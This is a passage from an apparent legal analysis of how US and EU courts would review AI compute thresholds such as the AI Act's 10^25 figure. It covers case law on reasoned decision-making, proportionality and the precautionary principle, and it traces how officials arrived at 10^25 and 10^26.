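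It is less clear how much of this applies outside environmental reports. The Court relied heavily on the fact that NEPA requires an agency only to study a project's consequences, not to avoid them, and expressly contrasted it with laws such as the Clean Air Act that limit what an agency may decide. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) leaves open whether the Court clarified the existing standards, modified them or announced new ones. The remark about scientific judgments more clearly applies beyond NEPA, because the Court presented it as settled administrative law and cited both *Baltimore Gas* and *State Farm*.

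An agency gets the benefit of its expertise only on questions it has visibly considered. In *Seven County*, the railway board had explained why it stopped its analysis where it did, calling the effects of future drilling speculative and noting that it had no authority over oil wells. In *Ohio*, the EPA had not answered the question put to it. *State Farm* fits the same pattern, since the Court let NHTSA discount the surveys, which it had discussed, but not ignore airbags. A commentary on Mondaq, a site that publishes articles by law firms, suggests that deference has always been flexible, with judges stressing it when they favour an agency's decision and stressing its limits when they do not. There is some truth in that, but four justices joined the majority in both *Ohio* and *Seven County*, eleven months apart, and the two decisions are easy enough to reconcile in this way.

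### Who decides what the statute means

Before a court considers the reasons for a threshold, it may have to decide whether the agency had the power to set one. Under the Supreme Court's 1984 *Chevron* decision, a court that found a statute ambiguous had to accept any permissible reading by the agency that administered it. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court overruled *Chevron* and held that the APA requires judges to use their independent judgment about what a statute means. They may still learn from the agency's reading, particularly if it is thorough, dates from around the time Congress passed the statute and has not changed since.

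After *Loper Bright*, courts still review an agency's factual findings and policy choices deferentially, as the APA requires. Congress can also give an agency discretion, for instance by telling it to define a term or to do what is "appropriate". The court then decides the limits of that discretion and checks that the agency reasoned properly within them, as *State Farm* requires.

The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have raised both kinds of issue. It relied on a power in the Defense Production Act to gather information about American industry. A judge would have decided independently whether that power extends to requiring regular reports from AI developers about their models and safety tests. If it does, the choice of which developers must report is a policy decision, for which the department would have needed only a reasonable explanation. A developer might therefore do better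 to challenge the department's power than the threshold it chose.

The wording of any future federal law matters for the same reason. If Congress imposed duties on "frontier models" without defining them, a court could prefer a different interpretation of the term to the one behind the agency's threshold. If Congress instructed the agency to set the threshold, the court would have to respect a reasonable choice.

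### When the agency must first find a risk

Some statutes require an agency to establish that a danger is serious enough before it regulates. The leading case is *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene case. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) lowered the limit for benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million in workplace air to 1. OSHA had good evidence of leukaemia among workers exposed to much higher concentrations, but little evidence of benzene's effects at 10 parts per million. It relied on a general policy that where no safe level of a carcinogen is known, the limit should be the lowest that industry can feasibly achieve.

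The Supreme Court struck down the new limit by five votes to four. The statute defined a workplace standard as one "reasonably necessary or appropriate" for safe or healthful employment. Four justices read this to mean that OSHA first had to show that the existing limit more likely than not left workers exposed to a significant risk, and that a lower limit would reduce it. Justice Rehnquist, the fifth vote, thought this part of the statute was unconstitutional because Congress had left too much to the agency. Courts have still followed the other four justices' reading.

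The four justices gave examples of what "significant" meant instead of defining it by a number. A one in a billion chance of fatal cancer from drinking chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, but a reasonable person might well consider a one in a thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol fumes significant. OSHA did not need scientific certainty and could use cautious assumptions, so long as reputable scientific opinion supported them. Justice Marshall objected in dissent that the requirement would leave workers unprotected when the evidence was still uncertain. OSHA then estimated the risk and set the limit at 1 part per million again in 1987.

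Whether an AI agency would need a finding of this kind depends on its statute. The information-gathering power in the Defense Production Act does not require one. A law that allowed an agency to restrict models posing an "unreasonable" or "significant" risk probably would, and it would then not be enough for the agency to say "we cannot rule out that these models are dangerous." AI has no equivalent of a workforce exposed for decades, so the agency would have to estimate the risk from capability tests, incidents and forecasts. *Baltimore Gas* suggests that a court would treat such an estimate generously, but only if the agency had made one.

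The seat belt case shows how much easier it is to justify a safety rule when nobody disputes the danger. The Supreme Court contrasted it with the benzene case. There was no doubt that seat belts save lives, so the only dispute was whether people would wear them.

### What happens to a rule that fails

Under the APA, courts must "set aside" unlawful agency action. Judges have usually taken this to mean that the rule no longer applies to anyone, which lawyers call vacatur. Some government lawyers and scholars argue that a court should relieve only the companies that sued. When the Supreme Court restricted nationwide injunctions in *Trump v. CASA* (2025), it expressly left open whether the APA allows courts to vacate rules.

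A court can also return a rule to the agency for better reasons and leave it in force in the meantime, which is called remand without vacatur. The federal appeals court in Washington set out the usual approach in *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1993). The commission charged its licensees annual fees but exempted non-profit educational institutions, and it had not adequately explained why others should not be exempt too. The court kept the fees in place while the commission tried again. It considered how serious the defect was, including the chance that the agency could repair it, and how much disruption an interim change would cause.

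Marotta, in *Deference Is King, Downstream Effects Are Dead Post-Seven County*, noted in 2025 that the Supreme Court had never ruled on this practice, though *Seven County* might implicitly endorse it. Justice Kavanaugh wrote in that case that a court need not overturn a project's approval because of a flawed environmental report unless there is reason to believe that a fuller report might have led the agency to refuse. The APA also requires courts to disregard harmless errors.

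Other courts give agencies less time to fix a poor explanation. In 2023 the SEC adopted a rule on share buybacks. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi found that the SEC had failed to respond properly to comments and gave it 30 days to fix this. The SEC missed the deadline and the court vacated the rule. Cooley PubCo (2024), a blog by the law firm Cooley, describes the case as one of the precursors of *Ohio*. Companies often have some choice of where to sue, and that choice can affect whether a badly explained threshold stays in force while the agency improves its explanation.

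A court could reasonably leave a reporting threshold in force if a better explanation could cure the defect. Reports burden companies less than, say, a ban on releasing a model, and the government would lose information if they stopped. A court would strike down a threshold that the agency had no power to set. Companies can also ask a court to suspend a rule before final judgment. The challengers in *Ohio* won only a suspension, which temporarily freed them from the plan.

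After a court sends a rule back, the agency can explain its original reasons more fully or make a new decision for new reasons, which normally means another round of comments. OSHA and the SEC reached their original decisions again, but the Transportation Department changed its decision. In 1984 it restored the requirement for passive restraints, while agreeing to drop the requirement if states with two-thirds of the population passed seat belt laws.

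### Questions for a threshold rule

A judge reviewing a federal agency's compute or capability threshold could work through these questions:

1. Does the statute give the agency the power to set this threshold and attach these duties to it? The judge decides this without deferring to the agency.
2. Does the statute require a finding first, for example that the models above the threshold pose a significant risk? If so, did the agency make the finding, and on what evidence?
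3. What is the threshold for, and did the agency consider only the aims and costs that Congress allowed?
4. What evidence did the agency have when it decided?
5. How does that evidence lead to this measure and to this level?
6. Does anything in the record point the other way, and did the agency explain why it was not persuaded?
7. Which alternatives were already in front of the agency, such as a capability test or an exemption for smaller developers, and why did it reject them?
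8. Which serious objections did commenters raise, and does the final rule answer their substance?
9. Where the evidence was uncertain, did the agency admit it and explain why it acted without waiting for more?
10. Are the government's lawyers defending the threshold with the agency's own reasons?
11. If the explanation falls short, could the agency probably repair it, and what would happen if the threshold lapsed in the meantime?

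## What EU courts demand of legislators and the Commission

An EU judge would ask several of the same questions, and could put them to the European Parliament and the Council as well as the Commission. But EU law separates the complaint that an institution did not state its reasons from the complaint that its reasons were wrong. American judges tend to treat the two together.

### Stating reasons and having good ones

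Article 296 TFEU requires legal acts, from legislation to Commission decisions about a single company, to "state the reasons on which they are based". Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, on good administration, also obliges EU bodies to give reasons for their decisions, but it does not apply to the making of general rules. A developer could therefore invoke both articles against the designation of its model, but only Article 296 against the 10^25 threshold.

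How much explanation an EU institution must give depends on the type of measure. It must always disclose its reasoning clearly enough for those affected to understand it and for the courts to review it. A decision about one company must address that company's circumstances. For a general measure, the institution need only describe the situation that led to it and the aims it pursues. If the main aim is clear, the European Court of Justice considers it "excessive to require a specific statement of reasons" for each technical choice.

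The Court applied this rule in *Kingdom of Spain v Council of the European Union* (2006), a case about cotton subsidies. In 2004 the Council stopped paying the aid through cotton processors and began paying farmers directly, with 35 per cent of the money tied to growing cotton and 65 per cent paid whatever the farmer grew. To receive the cotton payment, farmers had to keep the crop only until the seed pods opened, and Spain complained that the regulation did not explain why they no longer had to harvest it. The Court rejected the complaint because the preamble made the general aim of the reform clear. But Spain won the case on a separate argument, that the Council had not properly considered whether 35 per cent was enough.

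Arguing that a measure lacks reasons is separate from arguing that its reasons are wrong, and a claimant has to make both arguments. In *Commission v Sytraval* (1998), the Court explained that judges must raise a lack of reasons themselves, but can examine whether the reasons were correct only if the claimant disputes them. If a developer argued only that the AI Act fails to explain the figure of 10^25, the court would look for a general aim in the preamble. It would probably find one and reject the argument without considering any evidence about training compute.

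The first argument is stronger against individual decisions. The Commission must normally give a company its reasons with the decision, and it cannot supply them for the first time in court, which resembles the American rule from *Chenery*. But a company that wins only on this point may gain little, because the Commission can take the same decision again with a better explanation.

### How judges review technical decisions

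When a decision involves complex technical assessment, EU judges look for a manifest error. They do not choose between two defensible readings of the evidence. The claimant must bring enough evidence to make the institution's assessment implausible. Three judgments show what the institution itself must do.

The first case concerned a Japanese scanning electron microscope that the Technical University of Munich imported between 1979 and 1981 for research in chemistry, biology and geology. Scientific instruments were exempt from customs duty unless a European company made an equivalent one. German customs first admitted the microscope duty-free, but in 1982 demanded 31,110 marks. The university objected, and in 1983 the Commission decided that a Philips model was equivalent. The German court hearing the dispute doubted whether reviewing such decisions only for manifest errors gave importers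 enough protection.

In *Technische Universität München v Hauptzollamt München-Mitte* (1991), the Court of Justice left the Commission its discretion but held that this made procedural safeguards more important. The Commission had "to examine carefully and impartially all the relevant aspects of the individual case", hear the university as importer, and give adequate reasons. It had done none of these. It always followed the advice of a group of experts, but nothing showed that they knew the relevant sciences or had consulted anyone who did. The university had no chance to tell them what it needed the microscope for. The Commission had also copied its reasons from an earlier decision. The Court could therefore declare the decision invalid without deciding which microscope was better.

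The Commission may have to choose between its experts' advice and other evidence. In 1998 the Council banned four antibiotics that farmers added to animal feed to speed up growth, because it feared that resistant bacteria would pass from animals to people and make related medicines useless. One of the four was virginiamycin, which only Pfizer produced. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had advised that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had already banned it.

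The Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, upheld the ban in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002). It held that the institutions could depart from their committee's opinion if they gave specific reasons at a scientific level at least equal to that of the opinion. Reports by other expert bodies and new Danish research on the transfer of resistance in rats met this standard. In *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), a companion case about another of the antibiotics, the institutions had not obtained the committee's opinion on that drug. The court accepted this too, but only as an exception. The Commission could therefore set a threshold that its scientific advisers opposed, but it would have to give specific scientific reasons for disagreeing with them.

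The most demanding statement of the test comes from a merger case, *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005). Tetra Laval, the leading maker of carton packaging for drinks, wanted to buy Sidel, which made machines for producing plastic bottles. The Commission blocked the deal in 2001, predicting that Tetra Laval would use its strength in cartons to push customers towards Sidel's machines as drinks companies moved from cartons to plastic. The Court of First Instance annulled that decision, and the Court of Justice dismissed the Commission's appeal.

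The Court of Justice held that judges must check whether the evidence is "factually accurate, reliable and consistent", contains all the information needed to assess a complex situation, and is "capable of substantiating the conclusions drawn from it". The Commission's evidence on the growth of plastic bottles failed these checks. Only one of the three independent reports it cited gave figures for milk, and that report forecast slight growth. According to Agence Europe (2005), the Court agreed that the evidence was "insufficient, incomplete, insignificant, inconsistent and therefore inaccurate".

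In *Tetra Laval*, the Court considered careful review especially important because the Commission was making a prediction. The merger would cause harm only through a long chain of events, whose links were "dimly discernible, uncertain and difficult to establish". The same could be said of a claim that a model trained with a certain amount of compute will one day help someone cause a disaster. Under *Baltimore Gas*, by contrast, American courts give more deference to predictions at the frontiers of science. But *Tetra Laval* concerned a decision that stopped two particular companies from merging, though the EU courts have since used the same test in other fields, such as state aid. The test would fit a challenge to an individual designation better than a challenge to the 10^25 threshold, which the legislature set for everyone.

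### What the legislature must be able to show

EU judges give the Parliament and the Council more freedom than they give the Commission, particularly where a law involves political, economic and social choices. The cotton case shows the limits of that freedom. The Council wanted the payment tied to cotton to be high enough for farmers to keep growing it. To show that 35 per cent would be enough, it relied on a Commission table comparing the expected profit from cotton with that from other crops.

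The Commission calculated that a Spanish farmer would receive 1,789 euros per hectare of cotton, 750 from selling the crop and 1,039 from the subsidy. Subtracting 1,045 euros in costs left 744 euros, which was less than maize would bring (914 euros) but more than durum wheat (334 euros). The Commission's costs did not include the labour of farmers, their families and their permanent workers. Spain put the full costs at 1,861.81 euros or more, which would have meant a loss.

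The Commission replied that the labour figures varied inexplicably between regions and were hard to allocate among a farm's crops. The Court accepted that the data might be difficult to obtain, but held that this did not make them irrelevant. It did not decide whose figures were right. The Council had also failed to examine how the reform would affect the ginning companies. Raw cotton is worth little before ginning and cannot be transported far, so farmers could not keep growing it if the local plants closed.

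The Court annulled the scheme because the Council had not shown that it "actually exercised" its discretion, which requires considering all the relevant factors. EU institutions must at least be able to "produce and set out clearly and unequivocally the basic facts" behind a measure. This requirement is modest, but it applies to individual numbers. A legislature that left an important factor out of an AI threshold because it was hard to measure could expect a similar ruling.

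The institutions usually pass this test. After the 2015 terrorist attacks in Paris, the EU tightened its law on firearms without first doing an impact assessment, the Commission's usual study of a proposal's likely effects. The Czech Republic sued, and in *Czech Republic v Parliament and Council* (2019) the European Court of Justice held that legislators may do without such a study if they are "in a particular situation requiring it to be dispensed with" and have enough information from elsewhere. They had a 2014 evaluation of the existing law, nine other studies and the results of consultations with weapons experts, dealers and national authorities. Some of those studies linked the number of guns in a country to its rate of gun crime.

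The firearms law also set numerical limits. It banned certain semi-automatic weapons when fitted with magazines of more than 10 rounds for long guns or 20 for short ones, and some that could be folded to less than 60 centimetres. Poland argued that magazine capacity made no significant difference to how fast a gun could fire. The Court considered whether stricter gun laws could improve public safety and whether the limits identified the banned weapons clearly. It did not ask why the limits were 10, 20 and 60 instead of nearby numbers. That approach would help in defending a compute threshold, since 10^25 is at least clear.

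Five years later, a dispute about lorries showed the limits of this approach. In 2020 the EU required lorries in international transport to return to their company's base every eight weeks, to stop hauliers from setting up in a country where they did little real business. The Commission's proposal had not contained this duty, so its impact assessment did not cover it. Poland called the eight-week interval arbitrary. The Parliament and the Council pointed to assessments of other measures with the same aim, a haulage association's estimates for returns every three or four weeks, and studies that the member states had supplied.

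The Court annulled the duty in October 2024 because the Parliament and the Council had not established that they had enough information to assess whether it was proportionate (press release, *The Court broadly confirms the validity of the Mobility Package*, 2024). The Court did not say that eight weeks was the wrong interval.

In the same judgment, the European Court of Justice upheld a related time limit, which requires hauliers to organise work so that drivers can go home every three or four weeks. The Commission had assessed a rule of every three weeks, and the legislators adopted a somewhat looser one. The Court saw no need for another study, particularly since the final version was easier for companies to comply with. The legislature may have its information in any form and may use publicly available material.

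The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models were also added after the Commission's 2021 proposal. The compute threshold would not be invalid just because the original impact assessment did not examine it. But the Parliament and the Council would have to show what other information they had about the threshold, and the lorry case suggests that material on loosely related measures might not be enough.

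### Proportionality, step by step

The cotton scheme and the eight-week rule both failed the test of proportionality, a general principle of EU law. The test has three parts, and a measure must satisfy all of them.

A measure must be suitable, meaning that it can help to achieve a legitimate aim, even if it does not achieve it completely. A compute threshold would be unsuitable if training compute were of no use in identifying dangerous models.

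The measure must also be necessary. If several measures would work, the institution has to choose "the least onerous". A developer challenging a measure's necessity has to suggest a less onerous alternative that would be as effective. In the firearms case, the Czech Republic proposed better cooperation between police forces and stricter action against illegal guns. The Court answered that the studies recommended these steps in addition to tighter rules on legal guns, not as equally effective replacements. A developer could similarly argue for direct tests of a model's capabilities, but it would have to show that they would work as well as a compute threshold and burden companies less.

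Finally, the disadvantages must not be out of proportion to the aims. The firearms law allowed some collectors, museums and target shooters to keep banned weapons, and the Court counted these exceptions in its favour. The AI Act's procedure for rebutting the presumption of systemic risk might also help the 10^25 threshold pass this test, if developers have a real chance of using it.

In *Vodafone* (2010), the Court applied all three parts to a numerical limit. In 2007 the EU capped the price of mobile phone calls made while travelling in other member states. These had cost around 1.15 euros a minute on average, and the cap began at 49 cents, with a lower cap for calls received. The EU also capped the wholesale prices that operators charged each other. Vodafone and other operators argued that the wholesale cap alone would have been enough.

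The Court upheld both caps. It found the retail cap suitable for protecting customers from high prices. It considered a wholesale cap alone less effective, because operators might not have passed the savings on. The Court thought that protecting customers could justify even substantial losses for some companies, particularly since the cap was temporary. The Commission had compared several options in an extensive study before it proposed the law.

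The Court judges each of these points leniently when it reviews legislation. It asks whether a measure is "manifestly inappropriate" for its aim and does not require it to be "the only or the best possible measure". In the firearms case it repeated this test from *Vodafone* and added that the legislature must still base its choice on "objective criteria". The 10^25 threshold is objective in that anyone with the data can check whether a model exceeds it, but this does not show that the legislators had objective grounds for choosing it. Caps on roaming prices were easier to justify, because the Commission could compare the prices directly with what the calls cost to provide.

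### Acting before the evidence is complete

Officials who regulate advanced AI will often have to act before anyone knows how serious the risks are. The precautionary principle allows EU institutions to do this. Article 191 TFEU lists it among the principles of environmental policy, and the courts also apply it to public health and food safety.

In *Pfizer*, the Court of First Instance held that the EU institutions decide what level of risk is "no longer acceptable for society", while scientists assess how likely the harm is and how serious it would be. The institutions' decision is a political choice that in effect sets a threshold. They cannot act on a "purely hypothetical" risk or demand zero risk. They do not need conclusive proof, but the scientific data available at the time must adequately support the concern.

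The Court of Justice applied the principle to a numerical limit in *Afton Chemical* (2010). Afton made MMT, a fuel additive that contains manganese. In 2009 the EU limited manganese in petrol to 6 milligrams per litre from 2011 and 2 milligrams from 2014, because of concerns about health and damage to vehicles' emission controls. Afton argued that the evidence did not justify these limits, which the Commission had not originally proposed.

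According to the Court, the institutions must first identify the possible harm and then assess the risk comprehensively, using "the most reliable scientific data available". They may then restrict a product even if the studies are too few, inconclusive or imprecise to establish whether the risk exists or how large it is, provided that real harm remains likely if the risk materialises. The Parliament and the Council had considered scientific studies on MMT, and the Court upheld the limits, emphasising the legislators' broad discretion "in an area of evolving and complex technology". The law also required the Commission to develop a test method and allowed the EU to revise the limits based on the results.

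*Afton* is probably the most helpful of these judgments for anyone defending the 10^25 threshold, because the court accepted specific numbers in a law on the basis of incomplete science. But less manganese in the fuel meant less of the suspected harmful substance in the air, whereas training compute does no harm itself and is only a proxy for what a model can do. Legislators would therefore need evidence that compute is linked to dangerous capabilities, as well as evidence of the danger. A court might also accept the precautionary principle more readily for a model's help with making a biological weapon, which is a threat to public health, than for the AI Act's broader concerns about effects on society.

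An institution that relies on the precautionary principle cannot skip the assessment of costs and benefits altogether. In *BASF Agro v Commission* (2018), the General Court annulled most of the Commission's restrictions on fipronil, an insecticide suspected of harming bees. The Commission had not assessed the costs and benefits of acting and of doing nothing, although its own policy on the precautionary principle required it to. On the same day, the court upheld comparable restrictions on three other insecticides.

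The precautionary principle can also work against a rule that is too weak. Leonelli's *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise* describes it as an "inner limit" on the institutions' discretion. In 2007 Sweden persuaded the Court of First Instance to annul the EU's approval of paraquat, a weedkiller, because the Commission had not properly dealt with evidence of its possible dangers, including studies of a possible link with Parkinson's disease. If the Commission raised the 10^25 threshold to ease developers' duties, a member state could argue that it had not properly dealt with evidence of danger from the models that no longer met the threshold.

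### How this differs from American review

EU law is stricter than US law mainly because its requirements also apply to the legislature. In *Beach Communications*, the US Supreme Court upheld a distinction made by Congress on grounds that Congress might never have considered. The Council lost the cotton case because it could not show that it had considered the relevant costs. California could defend its 10^26 threshold with a plausible reason that its lawyers invented for the hearing. To defend the AI Act's threshold, the Parliament and the Council would need facts that the legislators had when they adopted the Act.

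*Firearms Regulation in the EU* (2020) compares the Czech case with *United States v. Lopez* (1995), in which the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on guns near schools. The Court said that Congress does not normally have to make formal findings, but that findings on how such guns affected trade between the states would have helped it judge whether Congress had the power to pass the ban. *Lopez* was about the limits of federal power, so it would not help a company whose only objection was that a threshold was badly chosen.

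EU law also goes further than US law on alternatives. *State Farm* required the road safety agency to explain why it had dropped airbags, which were already part of its rule. Under the EU's proportionality principle, a claimant can propose any less burdensome measure that would work as well, but a claimant challenging legislation must show that the legislature's choice was manifestly inappropriate.

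American law is stricter about the explanation itself. A federal agency that chose 10^26 operations would have to explain the number in its rule and answer serious objections to it. In *Ohio*, the EPA lost its interim case because it had acknowledged one objection but not answered it. The EU's legislators do not have to answer the comments they receive, and they need not explain in the preamble why they chose one number over another. They can also defend the law in court with studies not mentioned in it, as they did in the firearms case, whereas the agency's lawyers in *State Farm* could not rely on reasons that the agency had not given.

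Neither system normally allows an institution to rely on evidence it obtained after making its decision. The Commission published a study of the eight-week rule for lorries in February 2021, seven months after the legislators had adopted the rule. The study could not show what information the legislators had at the time, and the member states used it to argue that they had too little.

The differences matter less for thresholds that the Commission sets. If it changed the 10^25 figure by delegated act, it could keep its reasons fairly brief, as the Council did in the cotton regulation, but a court could examine its evidence for manifest errors. The Commission would be wise to give reasons that would also satisfy an American judge. EU law allows it to explain a technical choice in more detail than Article 296 requires, and a good explanation written at the time is the easiest way to prove that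 it considered the relevant factors.

EU judges, like American ones, can leave a defective measure in place until it is repaired. The Court of Justice suspended the annulment of the cotton scheme, partly because farmers might already have taken steps to adapt to it. More than a year later, the Commission produced the missing study, *Cotton Impact Assessment* (2007), with a new proposal that kept the 35 per cent. The Court did not suspend its annulment of the eight-week rule. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission will not reverse annulment of provision on return of vehicles*, the Commission said in January 2025 that it had no plans to bring the rule back.

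## The reasons officials gave for 10^25 and 10^26

To defend the AI Act's threshold, the Parliament and the Council would have to show what they knew when they chose it. The published documents explain fairly well why officials in Brussels, Washington and Sacramento wanted to count training compute, but they contain far less on why the EU chose 10^25 operations and the Americans chose 10^26.

### How the EU arrived at 10^25

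The Commission's 2021 impact assessment could not have supported the 10^25 threshold, because the rules on general-purpose models came later. Kutterer's *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (2024) reports that the Commission had mostly narrow models in mind, trained for one task such as classifying images. It asked model suppliers only to cooperate with the companies that built products on their models. The assessment estimated that the strict rules for "high-risk" uses would cover 5 to 15 per cent of AI applications, but that estimate does not help distinguish the largest models from the rest.

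The Council adopted its negotiating position in December 2022, days after ChatGPT appeared, and left the details on general-purpose systems to later measures. The Parliament's position of June 2023 put duties on foundation models of every size. Neither text distinguished between models by training compute.

By 28 November 2023 the draft had a compute threshold of 10^26. The figure appears in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note in which Spain, then holding the Council presidency, prepared the member states' ambassadors for the last round of talks. President Biden had used the same figure four weeks earlier. Under the Spanish text, a model would also have been presumed to have a significant market impact once 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to it. The presidency asked the ambassadors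 whether they could accept the proposal and raised two details, the measurement of energy use and an exemption for open-source models, but its covering note gave no reason for choosing 10^26 or 10,000.

Eight days later, *GPAI Compromise proposal* (2023), a draft from 6 December, set the threshold at 10^25, specified "cumulative" compute and dropped the presumption based on business users. The draft still referred to "points a) and b)" although the old point (b) had gone, apparently because the negotiators were working fast. On 7 December, Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) reported provisional agreement on the lower figure, citing the news site Euractiv.

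No published document explains the tenfold cut. One plausible reason is that a threshold of 10^26 would have covered no existing model, since outside estimates put GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, at about 2 × 10^25. Kutterer notes that the final deal also drew on an unpublished Commission text. If that text explains the change, it could be the most useful evidence the Parliament and the Council have for defending the threshold.

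The Commission described the threshold's purpose at a press conference a few days after the deal. According to a TechCrunch report, reposted as *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*, the aim was to capture the current generation of frontier models, but lawmakers had not discussed whether the threshold would cover any existing model, such as GPT-4 or Google's Gemini. Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act*, apparently about the same event, called it "completely unclear" whom the stricter rules were for. These are press reports of officials' remarks, not minutes of the talks, but a developer's lawyers would still cite them in court.

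France thought the EU AI Act's 10^25 threshold was too low, according to Open Future's *Compromise text approved by the Member States* (2024), but dropped its objection before the member states' ambassadors unanimously approved the Act in February 2024.

### The reasons in the Act and the Commission's later explanations

The Act's official reasons are in recitals 110 to 112. Recital 110, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, lists dangers such as models that copy themselves and disinformation that threatens democratic values. In AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, the legislators explained how such dangers justified a threshold based on a number of operations. They reasoned that systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities, and that cumulative training compute was "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" when the Act entered into force. They concluded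 that the Act should set an "initial threshold", to be adjusted as the technology changed.

Recital 112 adds a practical reason. Developers have to plan a large training run and reserve computing power in advance, so they know before the run ends whether the model will cross the threshold. According to Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*, they must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing. A test of the finished model's capabilities could not give this early warning.

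All of these reasons support counting compute, but they would support a threshold of 10^24 or 10^27 just as well. After the cotton judgment, such general reasons probably satisfy the duty to state reasons in Article 296, because the general aim is clear. The legislators made the threshold harder to defend on substance by adding that thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. A developer could ask what evidence had persuaded them that 10^25 was a strong predictor of any of these.

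The European Commission later explained the 10^25 threshold in *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers online by March 2025. It said the Act sets the threshold there "to capture the most advanced models" and, citing the research group Epoch AI, that training such a model would cost tens of millions of euros. Epoch AI published that estimate in 2024, after the negotiators had agreed on the threshold.

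The European Commission's *General FAQ*, published with its guidelines in July 2025, gives a slightly different explanation. It says that crossing the threshold suggests a model could have a significant impact on the EU market, either through its reach or through harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. Reach was also the basis for the business-user presumption that negotiators removed in December 2023, and the number of operations used to train a model is weak evidence of how many people will use it.

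The European Commission took the 10^25 threshold as given in its guidelines because guidelines cannot amend the Act. It consulted the public on them from 22 April to 22 May 2025 and changed the 10^23 indicator as a result, but it could not use the guidelines to act on industry objections to 10^25. One submission in the German parliament's lobby register, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, warned that the figure risked being "too blunt" and asked for a higher one.

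### How the Americans arrived at 10^26

President Biden gave no reason for 10^26 in Executive Order 14110, which set it only as a stopgap. The Commerce Department kept the figure in the reporting rule it proposed in September 2024. It estimated that no more than about 15 companies would have to report, and it invited comments on the thresholds. This was the best opportunity for a federal agency to document evidence and reasons for the number, but the department never had to answer the comments because it never issued a final rule.

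The department gave more of an argument in the preamble to its January 2025 export rule. The rule exempted open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and closed models less powerful than the best open ones, because there would be little point in restricting exports of something foreign companies could already match for free. That explains the exemption for weaker models but not the choice of 10^26, which would have been too low as soon as a strong open-weight model passed it. The department issued the rule as an interim final rule, taking comments only after publication, and abandoned it before responding to them.

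California has the fullest record of officials' reasons. SB 1047, a 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have imposed safety duties on developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations and over 100 million dollars to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the ones it covered, or more so. He wanted a solution informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes his veto message.

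Newsom then appointed a working group led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. The group reported in June 2025. According to Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, it thought compute thresholds might be the "most attractive option" and cautioned against thresholds based on properties of the developer, such as its number of employees. The group also warned that no single metric would be adequate, and urged lawmakers to allow both the metric and the number to be replaced. In the passage on scope that the Assembly committee quoted, the group described the EU's 10^25 threshold but did not recommend that figure or any other.

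The Legislature gave its reasons in the findings at the start of SB 53, which do not mention 10^26. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the findings. The Legislature wanted to track the frontier of AI research and warn the public of serious risks from "the very most advanced" systems, while sparing smaller companies behind the frontier. It also conceded part of Newsom's objection, finding that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future and that it might need to legislate again.

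The committee acknowledged that the bill's authors had raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from 100 million to 500 million dollars, and excluded models below the compute threshold, to meet opponents' concerns. The working group had cautioned against thresholds based on properties of the developer, but the committee defended the revenue threshold as a way to place stricter duties on companies with more resources. It also wrote that the bill "draws inspiration" from SB 1047, the AI Act and the working group's report, but did not explain why California had followed SB 1047 instead of the EU's lower figure. In one place the committee confused FLOP with FLOP per second.

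### The record compared

| Document | Reason for the threshold | Evidence cited | Before or after the number | Alternatives considered | Comments answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission impact assessment, 2021 | None; no compute threshold yet | None on general-purpose models | Before 10^25 | None relevant | None relevant |
| Council of the European Union note, November 2023 | None in the covering note | None in the covering note | Eight days before 10^25; proposed 10^26 | Business users, as an additional test | None published |
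| AI Act, recitals 110 to 112 | Compute approximates capability; developers know it early | "State of the art", with no source | Same time | Benchmarks, reach and individual designation, as supplements | No duty to answer |
| European Commission questions and answers, by March 2025 | Captures the most advanced models | Epoch AI's 2024 cost estimate | After | Adjusted or additional thresholds in future | None |
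| Erben and colleagues, October 2025 | "Likely" to capture the frontier at drafting | Research on compute and capability | After | 10^26; a threshold tied to the largest training runs | Not applicable |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | None | None | Same time | Later definition by the Commerce Secretary | None invited |
| Proposed reporting rule, September 2024 | Carries out the executive order | Estimate of companies affected | After the order | Left to commenters | None; no final rule |
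| Export rule, January 2025 | Controls only models ahead of open-weight ones | Comparison with open-weight models | Same time, reusing 10^26 | Exemptions for open and weaker models | None; withdrawn |
| SB 1047 veto message, September 2024 | Opposed regulation by size alone | None specific | Before SB 53 | Rules based on how and where a system operates | Not applicable |
| California working group report, June 2025 | Favoured compute with reservations; no figure in the quoted passage | Case studies and existing thresholds | Before SB 53 | Several metrics, and ways to change them | Took feedback on a draft |
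| SB 53 findings and committee analysis, September 2025 | Tracks the frontier, spares smaller companies | Working group report; testimony | Same time | Revenue tier; capability criteria in later reviews | No duty to answer |

Most of these documents were not written to justify a number in court, and some of the missing evidence may exist in unpublished files.

### Evidence that came later

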